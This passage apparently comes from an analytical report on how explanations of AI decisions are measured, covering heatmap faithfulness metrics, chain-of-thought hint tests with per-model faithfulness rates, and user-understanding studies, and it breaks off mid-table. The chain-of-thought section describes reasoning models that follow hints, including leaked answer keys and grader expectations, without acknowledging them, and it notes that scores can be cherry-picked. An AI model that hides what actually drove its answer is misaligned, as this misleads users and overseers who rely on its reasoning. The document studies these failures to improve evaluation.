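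Some of this disagreement comes from poor explanations. A third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were right only about half the time. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements, disagreement fell to 27%, which is still a lot for two auditors who examine the same system with the same tool. Knowing which examples one circuit got right also barely helped predict which ones another would get right. The study covers one model and one task, so the figures could be quite different elsewhere, but it shows that auditors with access to the internals can still have a problem much like the one testers have with heatmaps.

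### From worst to best

The freedom to choose settings is also an opportunity to cheat. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three heatmap methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons that contributed. The method they call Saliency measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations. They ran a deletion test twice, replacing the removed pixels with random noise the first time and with a blur the second:

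| Method | Score with noise (lower is better) | Score with blur (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Changing the fill alone moved LRP from worst to best. Both fills are common in published research, so reporting only one of these columns would not look suspicious.

Besides the fill, a tester has to choose how many pixels to remove at each step, whether to rescale the heatmap first, and how to turn the curve into a number. Wickstrøm and colleagues kept the last of these fixed and tried three step sizes, three fills and two rescaling options from the literature, giving 18 combinations. They then searched for the combination that most favoured a chosen method over its rivals. On a collection of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they were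 less able to change the result.

They also looked for the settings that gave a single method its best score, and reduced LRP's score on MNIST from 25.20 to 7.86. This drop is less alarming than it sounds because the scores seem to be totals rather than averages. A tester who removes 56 pixels at a time instead of 28 takes half as many readings and gets a much lower total. The difference in readings can't explain the changes in ranking, though, because all three methods had the same settings in those comparisons.

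Their remedy is to rank the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and average the ranks. Under each combination, the best method gets 0, the next gets 1 and the worst gets 2. They then divide each method's average by three, the number of methods. On MNIST, LRP comes first with 0.22, ahead of KernelSHAP with 0.37 and Saliency with 0.41. A developer would find this average much harder to manipulate than a single test.

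But somebody still has to decide which settings are reasonable. Saliency comes last with 18 settings, but if we apply the same formula to just the two columns above, it comes first with 0.17, ahead of LRP with 0.33 and KernelSHAP with 0.5. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a bad choice of settings could make manipulation easier, and that the calculation takes a lot of computation as the number of methods and settings grows. A rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. This may be the biggest drawback for a certifier, because the best of three methods could still be too inaccurate to rely on.

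A standards body could instead fix every setting in advance. Vendors could no longer pick the fill that suits their product, and two laboratories should get the same result. This would solve much of the reliability problem, but it wouldn't make the test valid. The body would need a reason to prefer noise to blur, and that choice might decide which method passes. It would also need different rules for different kinds of images. Replacing pixels with black makes sense for many photographs, but it may do nothing to a picture whose background is already black.

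### Randomising, retraining and repeating

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a check that needs neither a correct heatmap nor a fill. Replacing a network's weights with random numbers erases what it learned in training, so a heatmap that explains the network's behaviour ought to change. They compared heatmaps before and after randomising all the weights at once, cumulatively through the layers, and one layer at a time. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which should also lead to different heatmaps.

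*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that heatmaps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, were largely independent of the model's weights and training data. Such heatmaps can still look convincing. Tomsett and colleagues note that an edge detector, which outlines shapes and has no access to the classifier, produces pictures similar to those from several heatmap methods.

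Later work suggests that neither failing nor passing the check is strong evidence about a heatmap method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) showed that the result depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the check used composite pictures in which only one of the objects determined the label. Klotz and colleagues used a related check, which compares the heatmaps for two different labels, and found that "heatmaps" of purely random numbers got the best scores.

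*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) introduced a test meant to fix the problem of unfamiliar fills, called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). The tester removes the top-ranked pixels from every training image, trains a new network on the altered images so that the fill is no longer unfamiliar, and measures how much less accurate it is than the original. If the heatmaps found the important pixels, the loss in accuracy should be large. Many popular methods did no better than a random choice of pixels.

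After retraining, though, the tester is studying a different network. Suppose A and B always appear together, and the original network used only A. A perfectly accurate heatmap would highlight A. But when the tester removed A, the new network would learn to use B, accuracy would hardly fall, and the heatmap would fail the test despite being accurate. Tomsett and colleagues also note that ROAR needs a great deal of computing and can only grade a heatmap method as a whole, not an individual heatmap. Its score is therefore of little use to a patient who wants to know why a program flagged her scan.

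Tomsett and colleagues examined how reliable the metrics are. They trained one classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and made heatmaps with four methods plus an edge detector. They scored the heatmaps with deletion tests, removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first, and with a metric that removes single pixels and correlates the change in output with the heatmap's values. For each metric, they replaced the removed pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

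They then ranked the heatmap methods by their scores on each photograph, and used Krippendorff's alpha, the statistic that ITI's footnotes mention, to measure how well the rankings agreed. They found that the metrics could be unreliable on individual heatmaps, so a method's rank on one photograph did not reliably predict its rank on another. The choice of fill and other details significantly affected the scores. The metrics also did not seem to measure the same underlying quality, although all are supposed to measure faithfulness.

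### What testers can establish

Explanations can still be measured, and the best evidence for this comes from tests with a known answer, like Burt and Hall's simulated data. Yona and Greenfeld knew which object in each composite picture determined the label, and found that the heatmaps highlighted that object and ignored the other. A tester can also build a readable model, such as a formula that adds up points, hide it from the explanation software, and see whether the software recovers the points. This works well when each feature contributes separately, but less well for the A-or-B program.

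It is also uncertain how far such results apply to real classifiers. Tomsett and colleagues tried to make correct heatmaps for pictures that followed simple visual rules, but they could do so only with very simple models. The results from those models did not predict the results from more complex ones well. A certifier could still use known-answer tests to reject bad methods.

Researchers can also test the metrics themselves with MetaQuantus, a framework that Hedström, Bommer and colleagues introduced in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023). The tester first adds noise to the pictures or the network, but too little to change the predicted label. A good metric should give scores similar to the earlier ones and rank the explanation methods in the same order. The tester then adds enough noise to change the label, and the scores should shift and get worse. MetaQuantus combines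 the results into a number between 0 and 1.

Klotz and colleagues applied it to ten metrics on three collections of satellite and aerial images. The two faithfulness metrics scored 0.56 and 0.60. The best score, 0.79, went to a metric of how much a heatmap changes when the picture changes slightly. Disruptive noise should have lowered the metrics' scores, but one of the faithfulness metrics, a deletion test that removes whole regions, almost never gave a lower score. Its reliability rose from 0.61 when the test used a black fill and removed the most relevant regions first to 0.75 when it used an average-colour fill and removed the least relevant regions first. This partly answers Wickstrøm and colleagues, since it gives testers a reason to prefer some settings regardless of which method scores best.

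The same experiments show that a reliable metric may not be valid. Another metric of stability had a respectable MetaQuantus score of 0.68, but on two of the three image collections it scored random noise better than any real heatmap method. Both faithfulness metrics scored all five heatmap methods better than random noise on all three collections, but the top method differed between the two metrics and between collections. Metrics of this kind can apparently distinguish a heatmap from noise, but cannot reliably identify the best of several decent heatmaps.

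*Unifying VXAI* (2025), by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, is the broadest survey of these metrics. They found 362 publications that proposed a metric or a new version of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups, 18 of which directly measure faithfulness. The largest group compares explanations with known or human-marked answers, and the second largest contains deletion tests and similar methods. The survey found only two groups in use for written explanations. Researchers have developed separate tests for the written reasoning of language models.

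Dembinsky and colleagues also observe that "few metrics offer clear thresholds or benchmarks" for a good explanation. They advise using several complementary metrics with different reasonable settings, and comparing the results with random explanations. This is sensible for a researcher, but a certifier would still have to decide what to do when the metrics disagree. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) reports one such disagreement, in a comparison of two approaches over nearly 1,500 images. The deletion test showed no difference between them, the insertion test scored one higher, and two metrics of overlap with the marked object scored the other higher. Researchers have no agreed way to combine such results into one verdict.

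Deletion and insertion tests are still standard in 2026, with some precautions. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over tests with black, average-colour and blurred fills. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a heatmap method designed to maximise deletion and insertion scores, and tests it with two fills because the scores are known to be sensitive to such choices. Developers can also train the classifier itself to improve the scores, as *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) does. Because the scores are imperfect measures of accuracy, developers may end up with heatmaps that do well on the tests but are no more accurate. Dembinsky and colleagues see this danger in optimising for any metric.

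People who use explanations in their work often don't measure them. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners experienced with explanation methods. Most used feature attributions, but they named 16 different techniques, and such techniques can contradict one another on both credit data and images. Only 12 of the 34 had used quantitative metrics to evaluate their explanations. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it.

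## Faithfulness rates for the written reasoning of language models

Large language models seem to need no separate explanation software, because they can write out steps of reasoning in ordinary English before answering a question. This text is called a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to write it at length. If the bank used a reasoning model to assess loan applications, the text before a refusal might go through the overdue payments and the recent inquiries and end with "refuse". The bank could send that text to the applicant almost unchanged.

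A model's written reasoning can also influence its answer, which a heatmap cannot do. A language model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, including the reasoning so far. But the answer also depends on the question, so something in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes this as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. Readers can't see the shortcut, and the reasoning may be plausible whether or not the model used it. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't penalise reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached them.

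### The hint test

The usual way to look for such shortcuts is to create one. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023, and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a recent version:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

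The resulting percentage is the model's faithfulness rate. Young's hints include claims that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, that the model chose B in an earlier conversation, and that an automated grader expects B.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used six types of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 39% of the time overall for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Earlier that year, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) had found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models do.

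Like Burt and Hall's simulated data, the hint test gives the tester part of the correct answer in advance, but that part can be wrong. Any change to a prompt can change a model's answer, and some of the new answers will match the hint by accident. The test then marks the reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no influence. It also doesn't penalize a model for claiming that a hint influenced it when it didn't, so a model that attributed its answer to the professor in every text it wrote would score 100%.

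### Three rates for the same texts

Somebody also has to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much that decision matters. The data came from 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, and 498 questions from two standard benchmarks. In 10,276 cases a written hint had changed the answer to the hinted one, and Young classified all of them in three ways:

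- **Keyword search.** The software looks for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested".
- **Search plus panel.** Texts with a keyword match pass at once. Three language models vote on the rest.
- **Sonnet judge.** Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, reads every text and decides whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

The overall faithfulness rate was 74.4% with the keyword search, 82.6% with the search plus panel, and 69.7% with the Sonnet judge. With this many cases, sampling error is less than one percentage point either way, so a larger test would not have removed the differences between these rates.

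The gap varied greatly with the type of hint:

| Hint | Cases | Search plus panel | Sonnet judge | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model chose it before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Answer key from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

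(The keyword search is missing here because Young's figures for it by hint type imply an overall rate of about 82%, not 74.4%.)

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. On the professor hints, the two methods agreed in 56.5% of cases, only slightly more than chance would produce. One method accepted 97.3% of the texts and the other 53.9%, so they would have agreed on 53.7% even if they had ignored the content. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06.

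Two methods can also produce similar overall rates while disagreeing about many individual texts. On the grader hints the two rates are only 2.9 points apart, and Young concludes that the choice of method barely matters there. But the methods disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 texts, or 19%. These disagreements mostly cancelled out in the totals, which is fine for estimating an average but not for judging whether a particular explanation is faithful.

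Young attributes the disagreement to different definitions. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, then gives a careful analysis that also arrives at B. The keyword search accepts this text because it mentions the hint. The Sonnet judge requires the answer to depend on the hint, and rejects the text because it presents the hint as incidental. Of the professor-hint texts, 883 passed the search plus panel but not the Sonnet judge, and only 2 did the reverse.

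Young considers both readings defensible and doesn't choose between them. The choice seems to depend on what the reader needs. A supervisor who only wants a warning that someone slipped a hint into the question needs only a mention of the hint. The Sonnet judge's standard is better for a reader who wants to know why the answer is B, because the answer changed to B when the hint was added, but the text suggests it would have been B anyway.

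The search plus panel doesn't consistently apply either definition. According to *Lie to Me*, the panel received the same instructions about dependence as the Sonnet judge, but it never saw the texts that the keyword search had already passed for containing a mention. The panel can therefore only raise the keyword search's rate.

The two definitions probably don't explain everything. On the metadata hints, the Sonnet judge was more lenient because it counted vague phrases such as "expected format" as references to the hint. The panel also received only the first 4,000 characters of each text, roughly 1,000 tokens, while the median reasoning of one model, OLMo-3.1-32B, was 3,290 tokens long. Some acknowledgements may have come after the cutoff.

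### An 80% pass mark

Suppose a certifier required a faithfulness rate of at least 80%. The table gives Young's rates for each model, with passes in bold:

| Model | Keyword search | Search plus panel | Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | **94.4** | **97.6** | **89.9** |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4 | **94.7** | **84.9** |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | **81.0** |
| Step-3.5-Flash | **93.2** | **96.0** | 75.3 |
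| DeepSeek-R1 | **91.6** | **94.8** | 74.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | **85.5** | **91.2** | 73.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | **97.5** | **98.9** | 68.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 67.6 | 75.1 | 62.8 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5 | 67.4 | 60.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 70.9 | **80.2** | 56.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |

Five models would pass with the keyword search, seven with the search plus panel, and three with the Sonnet judge. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale passes with all three methods, and four models fail with all three. For the other seven, certification would depend on which method the certifier used.

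Grading the models relative to one another would not solve this. Qwen3.5-27B is the most faithful of the 12 models according to the search plus panel, but seventh according to the Sonnet judge. OLMo-3.1-32B goes from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order, but with only 12 models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.90. In *Lie to Me*, Young describes the relative rankings as stable across the two methods, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The rankings do agree fairly well on which models are least faithful, so a certifier could use either method to reject Seed-1.6-Flash.

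A certifier who chose one method would still have to decide how to weight the types of hint. Young's overall rates count every case equally, so hints that change more answers count for more. Weighting the five types equally instead lowers the search plus panel's rate from 82.6% to 79.1%, just below the pass mark, and the Sonnet judge's from 69.7% to 63.3%.

The rate also leaves out how easily a model follows hints. Each model received 2,490 questions with a written hint. By the Sonnet judge's count, Qwen3.5-27B followed a hint without acknowledging it about 415 times, and Seed-1.6-Flash about 369 times. Qwen3.5-27B still has a much better faithfulness rate, because it followed hints more than twice as often and acknowledged many of them. A user who worries about hidden influences might reasonably prefer Seed-1.6-Flash, even though it has the worst score in the table.

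Finally, the certifier has to decide which text is the explanation. Reasoning models usually write a long reasoning text and then a short reply, and many products show users mainly the reply. With a rougher keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the replies. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 93.0% and 0.0%. If the bank sent its applicant only the reply, she would learn nothing about the hint, even from a model that does well on this test.

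### Comparing studies

DeepSeek-R1 has a faithfulness rate of 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and between 74.8% and 94.8% in Young's. This gap doesn't establish that the model improved, and the judges may not account for all of it, because Young lists several other differences between the studies. Young's hints were more explicit. For example, Chen and colleagues hinted at the grader's expected answer with a snippet of Python code, while Young described the grading system in plain English. The company that served the model may also have updated it between the studies. Both studies used a version of Claude Sonnet as a judge, but Young thinks the newer version applied a broader definition of acknowledgement.

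Rates can be compared safely only within each study. Young's three rates for DeepSeek-R1 describe the same texts, so they differ because of how the texts were classified. Chen and colleagues used the same procedure to get 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the difference between those rates is some evidence about the models. Young's later study tested no Claude model, so it has no rate to compare with the 25%.

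Young recommends that researchers publish their judge's full instructions and report a range from at least two methods. This would be cheap, since the Sonnet judge cost $48.99 for all 10,276 cases. But no human labelled any of the texts, so the range shows how far the methods disagree without showing which is right.

### Silence about a hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Written reasoning has to compress a huge calculation into a few sentences, so it will always leave things out.

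The hint test, run on three small language models, classified at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful in every setting. Two other tests were then applied to those "unfaithful" texts. One replaces the text with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The other makes the model forget the knowledge behind a step of the reasoning. Many of the texts passed. With one hint, up to 60% of a model's "unfaithful" texts passed the dots test, and for the same model, at least half of the texts the forgetting test could be applied to passed it.

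They also let the models try again. If $n$ of the sampled texts end in the hinted answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ texts mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the questions. For the professor hint, one model reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that much of the silence was incompleteness.

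This is their weakest argument. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its texts would also have a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, and the applicant gets only one letter. They reply that random mentions should have produced similar growth for every type of hint, whereas the curves for two other types stayed nearly flat. But we would also expect flat curves if the models almost never mention those hints.

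Their causal evidence is better. They gave a model the original question, without a hint, together with the reasoning $c_h$ it had written when the hint was there. They compared the probability $p_h$ of the hinted answer with its probability after the original reasoning $c$:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

With the professor hint, the effect differed from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. So the reasoning carried some of the hint's influence and did not merely justify an answer the model had already settled on.

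But written reasoning can pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's hint leads a model to write a bad argument for B that leaves out the professor. The argument may well push the model towards B when the tester attaches it to the original question. It would then pass the causal test, but a reader still wouldn't know why the model started arguing for B. Zaman and Srivastava are right that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove the reasoning had no role in producing the answer. As with the bank's letter, whether the omission makes the explanation inaccurate depends on what is being claimed. Leaving out the hint would make "this is why I chose B" inaccurate, but not necessarily "these are some of the considerations".

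Their study also shows that automated judges can be unreliable. The language model they used to detect mentions of the hint agreed with their labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Real mentions were rare, so even a judge that never reported any would have matched their labels most of the time. They repeated the two alternative tests on texts without any hint words, and their conclusions held.

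### Changing the reasoning, the model or the question

The alternatives to the hint test also intervene in something and look at what happens to the answer:

| Test | What the tester does | Result that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short | The answer changes |
| Added mistake | Puts an error in one step | The answer changes |
| Filler | Replaces the reasoning with dots | The answer changes |
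| Paraphrase | Rewords part of the reasoning | The answer stays the same |
| Forgetting | Removes the knowledge behind a step from the model | The answer changes |
| Simulation | Changes the question | Another model can predict the new answer from the reasoning |

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used a simple version of the first kind of test, removing one sentence of the reasoning at a time and recording how often the answer changed. This doesn't require access to a model's weights, so they could test commercial systems. When the models had to label film reviews positive or negative, removing a sentence changed the answer 88.3% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and 0.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like GPT-5.4's "decorative".

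That may be unfair to GPT-5.4. If a review calls a film both slow and badly acted, either complaint is enough to make it negative, as in the A-or-B program. Removing one wouldn't change the answer, so an accurate list of both would fail. Basu and Chakraborty's follow-up supports this reading. They wrote artificial reviews, some with a single cue and some with conflicting ones, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For Claude Opus, 3% of removals changed the answer with a single cue, and 35% did with conflicting cues. So the score depends partly on the question, as a deletion score depends partly on the picture.

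Tests that remove one sentence at a time can also fail to show the value of the reasoning as a whole. Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese model, solved 2% of a set of maths problems without written reasoning and 96% with it, yet removing single sentences changed only 1.4% of its answers.

Two of the models also appear in Young's study, and they rank differently on the two tests. According to the Sonnet judge, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints more often than MiniMax-M2.5 (84.9% versus 73.1%). But removing a sentence changed 0.3% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers on film reviews, compared with 37.1% of MiniMax-M2.5's. The tests used different questions, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a buyer who saw only one result could easily choose the wrong model for their purpose.

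The forgetting test comes from *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek and colleagues, 2025). The tester retrains the model to forget the knowledge that one step relies on, then asks for an answer without any written reasoning. If forgetting any one step changes the answer, the whole text counts as faithful. According to Tutek and colleagues, a negative result may mean that the reasoning is unfaithful, that the retraining failed to remove the right knowledge, or that the model had another valid way to reach the same answer. The test works only on questions where the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, which excludes the questions on which the reasoning made the most difference.

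Simulation comes closest to what the refused applicant needs, because she wants to predict what would happen if she changed something. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave one model's reasoning to a second model, which had to predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In one setting, the original question contained a cue such as the professor's opinion and the changed question did not. They scored the predictions with

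$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{true positive rate} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})}$$

where a positive is a prediction that the cue changed the answer. This solves the problem of false confessions. If the reasoning always blames the professor and the second model believes it, both rates are 1 and the score is 0.

Simulation has its own weakness, because the score depends on the second model. A good predictor may not need the reasoning to guess the new answer, so Hase and Potts also measured how well it did without the text. Like the user tests that Jacovi and Goldberg criticised, simulation mainly measures whether an explanation is useful for a task.

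### Do gains on one test carry over to another?

If these tests all measured faithfulness, training a model to do better on one should usually improve its scores on the others. Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning that made their answers easier to predict. Scores rose by 35 points on questions with cues, but accuracy rose by only 2 points when the researchers trained and tested on more general changes, such as swapping "most" for "least". The gains from the cue training did not extend to cues that argue *against* an answer. During training, a model rewrote its own unhelpful texts to state that a cue had influenced it, so it may have learned to report one kind of influence rather than to describe its reasoning more accurately in general.

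Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the question more directly in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They had three models write several reasoning texts for each question and scored them with one test. They then trained the models towards the best-scoring texts and measured how their scores on the other tests changed. They left out the hint test because Young had shown how much its results depend on the judge.

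Training on one of the first four tests in the table raised the forgetting score in 40 of 48 combinations of model, data and method. Training on the forgetting test raised the other scores in 47 of 55. This is evidence that the tests have something in common, although many of the gains were only a few hundredths of a point on a scale from −1 to 1.

Gains carried over less reliably among the first four tests, in 96 of 144 combinations. Training on added mistakes made the paraphrase score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a model scores better on the paraphrase test if its answer stays the same when the reasoning changes, but better on the other three if its answer changes. A model can become more sensitive to every alteration, including harmless ones.

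The way scores are calculated is not the main source of these disagreements. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) scored the effect of the same interventions in three ways and found correlations of at least 0.67 between the scores, two of which gave almost identical rankings. A standards body could therefore probably settle how to calculate a score once it had chosen what to alter, but that choice is harder.

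Looking inside the model hasn't yet provided a reference for checking the tests. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal concepts that were active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning. The overlap was generally high, but removing the shared concepts was only 8% more likely than usual to have a large effect for texts with above-average overlap. Some concepts that affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

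Jia and colleagues split faithfulness into three properties. The reasoning should be sufficient to determine the answer, complete enough that the prompt adds nothing more, and necessary in the sense that changing it changes the answer. To check their metrics, they compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four language-model judges, one model acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and the other 54.3%. Most of the metrics they went on to use ranked the models in the same order, but one metric of necessity reversed the order. With only two models, a metric has an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck. The check also assumes that acknowledging a hint is a good sign of faithfulness, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

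Sun and colleagues say that no gold-standard metric exists and that they did not test whether any of theirs is valid. They combined two versions of a Llama model, one trained on early answering and one on filler. In the combined model, the early-answering score rose from 0.12 to 0.38, the filler score from 0.15 to 0.38 and the added-mistake score from 0.10 to 0.23. The paraphrase score, which should be zero, moved from −0.02 to −0.04. These results show how a developer could exploit the lack of a gold standard, by reporting only the first three scores and advertising a large gain in faithfulness.

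## Testing whether people understand an explanation

Most tests of explanation accuracy can run without anybody reading the explanation. Meaningfulness can't be tested that way, because it depends on the reader. Phillips and colleagues review studies that measure it in four main ways. A tester could try all four on the bank's letter, which blames the refusal on overdue payments and too many recent inquiries:

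| Measure | What the tester does | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Asks applicants how well they understand the letter | The feeling of understanding |
| Prediction | Asks what the program would decide if a detail changed | Knowledge of the program's behaviour |
| Real task | Checks whether applicants go on to fix the right thing | Usefulness |
| Complexity | Counts the reasons in the letter | Length |

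Researchers call the second quality simulatability, because the reader simulates the program.

The letter would get a good complexity score because it gives only two reasons, and most applicants would probably say they understood it. But an applicant can understand the letter and still be unable to predict the program's decisions. If the tester asks which single change would have got the applicant her loan, anyone who relies on the letter will choose the overdue payments or the inquiries. Both answers are wrong, because only paying down her credit cards would have brought her total under the limit.

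A reader can predict the program's behavior wrongly because the letter is confusing or because it is clear but misleading. A tester can tell which by asking the reader first what the letter says and then what the program would do.

### Ratings of satisfaction

The satisfaction scale that NIST's report cites comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system. One item in the draft scale reads "I understand this explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works." In others, users rate whether the explanation "has sufficient detail", "seems complete" or "is useful to my goals".

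Hoffman and his co-authors asked 35 people at a meeting of explainability researchers whether each item on the scale was essential, useful or unnecessary, and found reasonably high agreement that the items were relevant. The items were also consistent with one another, which is one form of reliability. There is much weaker evidence that the scale distinguishes good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of topics such as cruise control and hurricane forecasts. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The bad explanations were also easy to spot because they were sparse and contained irrelevant details and false statements.

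An explanation that reads well but contains no information is a harder test. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the ages at which invented couples and individuals should claim Social Security, the US state pension, to get the most money. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. One group got useful explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later because the monthly payments will be higher. Another group got empty ones, for example that claiming at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. A third group got no explanations. All three groups then did ten more cases without help.

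The average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. Useful explanations were clearly better than empty ones. Their advantage over no explanation was less certain, since it was statistically significant for the bonuses people earned but not for their errors. Yet the two groups given explanations differed in their satisfaction with the AI agent by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale.

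This is good evidence against relying on satisfaction, but it isn't a direct test of Hoffman's scale. Only one of the three statements behind the satisfaction score mentioned explanations, and the other two were about enjoying the agent. When people rated how much the explanations had helped them, Shymanski and colleagues could show neither that the groups differed nor that they were equal. But people who made smaller errors rated the explanations as more helpful, so the ratings contain some information, though they may partly reflect how well people thought they had done.

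Asking for more ratings may not help much. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reports that people who were satisfied with an explanation also tended to rate it highly for trust, completeness and consistency. A certifier who collected all four ratings might mostly be measuring the same general impression.

### The house-price experiments

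*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on prediction. The researchers recruited 3,800 people online to estimate apartment prices in New York, most of them with the help of a model. In the main experiment, which had a two-by-two design, the model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its whole formula or only its predictions.

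Everyone saw the same apartments and the same eight facts about each. With one exception, the two models also gave the same predictions once rounded. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers calculated two distances:

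$$\text{simulation error} = |m - u_m| \qquad \text{deviation} = |m - u_a|$$

Here $m$ is the model's prediction, $u_m$ is the participant's guess at that prediction, and $u_a$ is the participant's own estimate. Suppose the model predicts that an apartment is worth $1.2 million. A participant who guessed that the model would predict $1.1 million, and who thinks the apartment is worth $1 million, has a simulation error of $100,000 and a deviation of $200,000.

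People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. If a model is meaningful when people understand how it works, the simple visible model was the most meaningful, and the experiment successfully measured this.

But these people did not follow the model any more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments. They reported a quarter of a point more confidence in it on a five-point scale, but that difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

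The researchers also included an apartment that the model got badly wrong. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. An invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms therefore got a prediction $700,000 higher than it would have had with one bathroom and the same floor area. Here a large deviation is a good sign, because it means that the person noticed the problem. One might expect people who could see the formula to notice it more easily. In three of the four experiments they corrected it less:

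| Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | Original New York prices | People corrected the error less |
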